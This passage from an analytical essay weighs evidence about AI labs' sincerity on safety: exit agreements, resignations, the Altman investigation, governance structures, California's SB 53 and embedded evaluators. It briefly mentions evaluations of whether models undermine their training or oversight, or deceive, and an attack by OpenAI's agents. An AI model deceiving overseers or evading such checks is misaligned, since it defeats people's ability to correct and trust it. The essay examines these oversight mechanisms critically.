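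The agreements are also evidence about OpenAI. Many ordinary companies pay departing staff extra in return for silence, and former employees can be unfair. But OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned, and it kept the threat secret while asking the public to trust its account of its own safety work.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 after Oliver Habryka raised the matter publicly. McCandlish said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said Anthropic had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since June 1, before Habryka's complaint but after Vox's reports about OpenAI. The clauses seem to have covered fewer people than OpenAI's and did not threaten vested shares.

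Such agreements make silence hard to interpret. Suppose ten people leave a safety team and one of them criticizes the company. If all ten are free to speak, the other nine may have had no serious complaint. If they have signed away their right to criticize, all nine may agree with the one who spoke. The agreements also put the most pressure on senior people, who have the most shares to lose and usually know the most.

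### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Mills reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. By that schedule, he would have received his first shares in early November, shortly before the company went public. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he won't make up the loss at a rival lab. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but they had worked there for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

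Nobody has published how much Coxon gave up, and he still owns equity in OpenAI, which could in principle benefit from an attack on Anthropic. But he accused both companies and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Such a ban would probably reduce the value of his remaining shares. Skeptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive article ready 18 minutes before his posts. This shows that he planned the announcement, but anyone with a message might do that, so it is little evidence of whether he meant it.

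His allegations were narrower than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to force it to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

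Coxon's main charge was a prediction about incentives, which an outsider could also have made. He worked on pretraining, and he might not have known if the safety teams had skipped a step.

He was in a better position to observe how executives talk. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts said executives "express fear privately" but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect leaders to sound more frightened in public than in private. One person's impression is limited evidence, but it bears directly on whether the leaders believe what they say.

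Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

Hubinger's reply is better evidence than most statements by current employees. He knows the alignment work better than Coxon did, and he admitted its weakness while his employer was preparing to sell shares. The admission doesn't explain why he stays. He may stay because he thinks he can lower the risk from inside, because he likes the pay, or for both reasons.

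Dario Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published his first essay on slowing down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. But he wrote in the essay that setting a slower pace doesn't mean halting training, whereas Coxon was open to a ban. As paddo sees it, the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should control the technology.

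paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The first part is nearly right, since contradicting a popular former employee would probably have hurt Anthropic more than agreeing with him did. The second part was premature, because paddo wrote it on the day of the interview. Anthropic delayed its next model that November, though nothing shows that Coxon's resignation was the reason.

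### What a resignation shows about the company

Jan Leike probably gave up less than Coxon, but he revealed more about his employer. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic hired him the same month, so he stayed in his field and soon had shares in another lab. But he had led the team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, so he knew how hard that computing power was to get. Other people familiar with the team later gave Fortune a similar account.

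Whether someone who resigns is right about the company depends on what they could see and how well they judged it, not on how much they gave up. Coxon's resignation is therefore better evidence about him than about Anthropic, and the reverse is true of Leike's resignation from OpenAI. The public paid far more attention to Coxon. By paddo's count, his first post had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's.

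A single protest resignation would reveal little about a large company, even if the person gave up a fortune. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If a perfectly careful lab still lost one employee in a thousand to protest resignations each year, a lab of that size would lose about five. A cluster of departures from one small team is more informative, especially if the people who leave independently describe the same incident.

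It also matters whether the complaint can be checked. "They are racing" is hard to test, whereas emails could confirm "We asked for computing power on these dates and the company refused", though few people can take emails with them when they leave. When someone resigns over safety, a journalist or regulator could ask which decision she objected to, who else was present and what the company said in its defense.

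### The statement by 1,386 employees

In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people signed. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

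The signers asked for the means to slow everyone down later if that became necessary, but they did not ask their own employers to slow down. A lab could agree to that request without giving up a customer or delaying a model.

Signing also took little courage at many of these companies, because the bosses had signed. The list includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. An Anthropic employee who saw the names of at least five co-founders may have found it more awkward not to sign. Someone whose managers opposed the statement would have taken a greater risk by signing, so their signature would be better evidence of commitment.

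An employee who is pretending can sign as easily as a sincere one, so a thousand signatures are no better than one at telling them apart. The signatures also weren't independent, since people often sign after their colleagues do. The 1,386 signers are a minority of the staff at these companies, although those who didn't sign may have been busy or disliked the wording.

The statement is more useful as evidence of what people believe. Most signers had little to gain by lying, and the list shows employees how many of their colleagues share the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave the latter as his reason for signing. He added that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. This goes further than the statement in what it would require of companies, including his own.

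An earlier letter had far fewer signers but was probably riskier to sign. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, asked AI companies to let their staff criticize them over risks. Six signed anonymously, which suggests they expected to be punished.

Even employees who threaten to quit may be risking little. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they might leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and many were hoping to sell shares in a deal that his removal put in doubt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman days earlier, also signed, but not as a sign of trust in him. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports.

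### The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman

One way to test a leader's sincerity is to compare what he says in public with what he tells colleagues. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people. They also obtained the memos that Sutskever compiled for OpenAI's board in 2023 and, according to Tech Brew, over 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while working at the company.

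In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said they had found a long pattern of alleged deceptions, many of them trivial, but no single decisive piece of evidence. The allegation most directly about safety was that Altman had misled board members and executives about which safety tests a product required. Marantz also said that during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. Altman could answer that OpenAI's agreement was meant to protect similar limits.

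The journalists also described how Altman's account of the danger had changed. Many people told them that he recruited frightened researchers to OpenAI by saying he was just as scared. The pitch worked, and Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join. Altman once wrote that a superintelligence could kill everyone by accident if its goals didn't match ours. By 2026, according to Marantz, he was describing a problem more like social media algorithms that waste people's time.

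Marantz thinks Altman must have been lying at one time or the other, but people can change their minds, as Amodei seems to have done in the opposite direction. Marantz's better point is that Altman redefined the problem rather than saying new research had reassured him.

Farrow doesn't consider Altman a villain, and he thinks Altman often believes what he is saying at the moment he says it. He says Altman senses what the other person wants and tells them he wants it too. If Farrow is right, asking whether Altman "really meant" his warnings won't settle much, because he could have felt the fear while talking to frightened researchers and still have been unwilling to give up anything for safety later. OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 is better evidence than his old warnings or his newer optimism, because the company gave something up.

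The memos have an advantage over later interviews, because Sutskever wrote them before he founded a rival company. But he was collecting examples of dishonesty to make a case against Altman, so he had no reason to include times when Altman told the truth. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had been considering how to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that one or more of the independent directors asked him to collect supporting screenshots.

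Others have made similar accusations under oath. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Helen Toner described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the board had heard that others were copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

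Their agreement is some evidence, though weaker than if they had reached the same view separately. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati and Amodei now run competing companies, though Amodei was still at OpenAI when he wrote in his private notes that its problem was "Sam himself", a line Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* quotes from the investigation.

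Farrow and Marantz also found that Altman's rivals were spreading damaging claims about his private life. Many people in the industry repeated these claims as common knowledge, but months of checking turned up no evidence for the most persistent one. The number of insiders who repeat a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true.

Altman called the article "incendiary" in a statement he published after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. He also conceded part of the criticism. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying he wasn't proud of avoiding conflict or of how he handled the dispute with the old board, and that he was sorry to people he had hurt. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said there had been misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board.

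KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in Musk's lawsuit. But Musk had sued over the company's turn away from its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was honest with his colleagues.

Most of this evidence concerns Altman's honesty rather than his commitment to safety. But honesty matters a great deal to a board that depends on the chief executive to tell it whether a model has passed its tests.

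### When the doubters have left

Asking a lab's current staff whether they trust it can give a misleading answer, because the people who trusted it least may have left. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom half trust its leaders and half think they are reckless. Over two years, 40 of the doubters and 5 of the others leave. Of the 55 who remain, 45 trust the leaders. The share who trust the leaders has risen from 50% to 82%, although nobody changed their mind and the lab's conduct stayed the same.

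Former employees are a biased sample too. In this example, 40 of the 45 people who left are doubters, so a journalist who interviewed only them would find that 89% distrusted the lab. She would have to interview current employees as well to learn the original share of doubters.

Such departures can also change how a lab behaves. Farrow said that OpenAI's leaders once considered a plan to have countries such as China, Russia and the United States bid against one another for its technology. Some employees threatened to quit, and the plan went no further. OpenAI says the plan was one of many ideas. A similar plan might meet less resistance if the people most likely to object have already left.

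In 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, published estimates of how many employees were still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way around. The ratio for Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1.

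These figures suggest that people wanted to work at Anthropic, perhaps partly because they trusted it on safety. But the company was also growing fast and its shares were rising in value, so staff had good financial reasons to join and stay. Counts of moves also depend on company size. If one lab has three times as many engineers as another and the same fraction of each moves to the other, three times as many people will move to the smaller lab as to the larger one. And the figures cover employees in general, most of whom don't work on safety.

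Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that departures had left about 16. Losing nearly half of such a team within months suggests a problem particular to that work. But the figures are his estimates, and some who left may have wanted a change or a better offer.

A lab could make such numbers more useful by publishing how many people leave its safety teams each year compared with its other teams, and by letting an outsider interview those who leave about their reasons. The interviews would matter most for people like Coxon. A count of moves between labs would have shown him as a gain for Anthropic when he arrived from OpenAI and a loss when he left four months later, but not why he made either move.

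## Can rules and outside checks replace trust in motives?

If nobody can be sure what an AI company's leaders want, it may be better to limit what they can do. A sincere lab in a close race may release a dangerous model because it expects a careless rival to do so anyway. A lab that only pretends to care about safety will behave well if the penalty for misbehaving is large enough.

Suppose releasing a model before finishing its safety tests is worth 50 to a lab. A pretender ignores the danger, while a sincere lab counts it as a loss of 30. The table shows what each would gain from an early release. The expected penalty is the fine times the chance of getting caught.

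| Expected penalty | Sincere lab's gain | Pretender's gain | Who releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | Both |
| 30 | −10 | 20 | Only the pretender |
| 60 | −40 | −10 | Neither |

Motives change the outcome only in the middle row. A strong rule can also become a moderate one if the lab can avoid getting caught. A fine of 600 amounts to an expected penalty of 60 if the lab has a 10% chance of getting caught, but only 30 if it can hide enough to halve that chance.

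Rules also leave gaps. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation, which leaves whoever is in control to decide what happens in the rest. A law might require tests before a "release" without saying whether that includes letting 500 employees use the model. A lab that worried about the danger would test the model anyway, while one that only pretended to worry would ask its lawyers whether it had to. The pretender would also have more reason to lobby for a weaker rule, so motives can affect how long a rule lasts.

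### Why a nonprofit can be easier to trust

Decisions that rules and outside checks don't cover can be left to people who can't profit from them. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this idea to explain why nonprofits are common where customers can't judge what they are paying for. Someone who pays a charity to feed strangers abroad can't see whether the food arrives. A business owner could deliver half of it and keep the rest of the money. A nonprofit can pay salaries but can't distribute profits to owners, so its managers have less to gain by cheating.

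Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this mathematically in 2001. In their model, the founder of a nonprofit can take a surplus only as perks, such as a nicer office, which are worth less to her than cash. Suppose that secretly lowering quality saves $10, but the guilt or harm to her reputation is as bad for her as losing $6. If she owned a for-profit firm, she could keep the $10 and come out $4 ahead, so she would cheat. In a nonprofit, if the $10 bought perks worth only $4 to her, she would end up $2 worse off, so she would stay honest. Customers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more, so even a selfish founder may choose to run one.

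Nursing homes provide some evidence, since families can't easily judge the care. A 2009 BMJ review by Comondore and colleagues covered 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes. In 40, every statistically significant comparison favored nonprofit homes, and in 3, every one favored for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or showed no clear difference.

The safety of an AI model is at least as hard for outsiders to judge. But a ban on distributing profits only weakens the financial motive, and the head of a nonprofit lab might still want to be famous or to build superintelligence first.

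### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but it needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission rather than to investors.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days because the board couldn't make the staff stay. Many employees held a stake in the for-profit subsidiary, so the board depended on people with the financial motive that a nonprofit is supposed to weaken.

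The crisis tested the board's power more than its commitment to safety. The directors had said only that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would give up control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The structure it adopted that October removed the cap on investors' profits and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and Microsoft with about 27%.

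The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release, and the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. The attorneys general obtained these terms as conditions for not opposing the deal, so they are harder to drop than a promise in a safety framework.

But at first nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. There seems to be no public case of the committee overruling management, which could mean that management has behaved well or that the committee is reluctant to act. Any director also has a reason to hesitate, because the staff and investors could revolt again, as they did in 2023.

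### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, but its legal form lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their successors after consulting the company.

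The trust has used this power slowly. Under the published timetable, it could have chosen three of the five directors by late 2024, but by May 2025 it had chosen only two, the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. The directors it chose became a majority in 2026. There seems to be no public case of them blocking a management decision.

Anthropic's rules required it to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing its scaling policy, but only the board had to approve the change. The trust therefore had no veto when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its main power is to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a disagreement about one model.

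Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees behave foolishly, but it also makes the trust weakest when nearly all the investors want the same thing. Anthropic's listing has at least made such terms easier to check, because public companies have to disclose them.

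### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and explain any major change to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

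The law requires a lab to keep its current promises but doesn't specify what they should be. A lab with a weak framework can comply easily, and one that finds its framework too strict can publish a weaker version. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 18 minutes when its revenue was running at $30 billion a year. The embarrassment of being sued by the attorney general might deter a lab more than the fine would.

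SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, so the state depends heavily on what labs report and what employees reveal. The law forbids labs to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Contracts can't take away the right to make these reports, which limits exit agreements like the one OpenAI gave Daniel Kokotajlo. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

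SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably wouldn't have qualified, although an older California law protects workers more broadly when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can look for things that a lab would not report. Anthropic named its first, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Dario Amodei promised to admit such evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each company expects to invest at least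 $1 billion over five years.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own its stock or depend on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers running the project might not want to lose such a client.

According to the same announcement, Anthropic had begun giving the nonprofit METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team got company equipment and desks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) states that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

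In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

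That is a sensible reason for secrecy, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race worse. But a lab could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say what kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly how much they can't see, but they still have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

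*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

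Bass (2026) made a harsher accusation on X, that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He argues that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic stock now worth more than $7.7 billion into his foundation, which funds much of the AI safety field. He concludes that METR and its funders have too much money at stake to let Anthropic fail.

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and can't take donations from frontier lab employees or at their direction. Moskovitz's foundation is not among the donors it names, though the list is incomplete. By METR's account, then, the payroll claim is wrong, but METR does have indirect links to AI companies. It has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first major funding round.

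The problem goes beyond METR. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that Coefficient's future giving depends partly on AI companies' share sales. A damning report could therefore make an evaluator's donors poorer. But people who donate because they fear an AI catastrophe might also reward an evaluator for finding a real danger.

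METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A captured evaluator might publish small criticisms to look independent, but it would probably have avoided raising the threshold concern at that time.

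Jobs may be a greater temptation than donations. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. Bak-Coleman (2026) found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people assessing Anthropic for METR was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this, but could still answer "no" on a standard checklist that asks only whether an evaluator works for the company during the evaluation. Some scientific journals ask about competing interests from the previous four years.

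An accountant can compare a company's books with established standards, but even the most independent AI evaluator lacks agreed methods. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. METR once described its role more modestly, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

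### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In September 2026, Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight.

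The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch problems such as deception. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

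In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators also have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, which could discourage the employees with the most to say from talking. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

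In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A cautious start is reasonable when outsiders will handle valuable secrets, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. If that access doesn't arrive, Mowshowitz's suspicion will look much better supported.

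Transluce's contract has two useful protections. OpenAI could still refuse an awkward request for access, but Transluce can tell the public which requests were refused. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

### A standards body and the Paris Call

A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Karpf points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them, under threat of heavy fines. Without such a law, he expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require frontier labs to admit evaluators.

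*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees, and most of those that deal with the public must belong to it. But FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without those powers would be more like the chemical industry's early code.

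Elon Musk suggested that labs test each other's models. A rival would be keen to find flaws, but it would also gain by exaggerating them. The lab being tested might also reasonably worry about what else the rival would learn.

Governments have not supplied the missing enforcement. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Such loose terms would make it hard to show that a signatory had broken its promise.

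| Check | Claim it tests | Who pays the checker | What happens on failure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The lab follows its own framework | California | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Trade secrets, and risks the framework omits |
| Accenture at Anthropic | New models and safeguards work as Anthropic says | Anthropic | No announced consequence | Unclear, as no reporting standard exists |
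| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's account of its risks is sound | METR's donors | METR can publish its disagreement | Most of the key evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests catch bad behavior | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs | Public criticism and a report to the Foundation's committee | Results on internal models |
| Proposed standards body | Models are safe enough to release | Undecided | Undecided | Probably use inside the lab before release |
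| Paris Call | Labs allow testing and share alerts | No assigned checker | No set penalty | Whatever signatories think inappropriate to test |

None of these checkers can stop a release on its own authority. Most of the checks also reveal little to the public about models that a lab uses only internally, although a lab may use its most capable model to speed up its research for months before releasing it to customers. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public can't read them.
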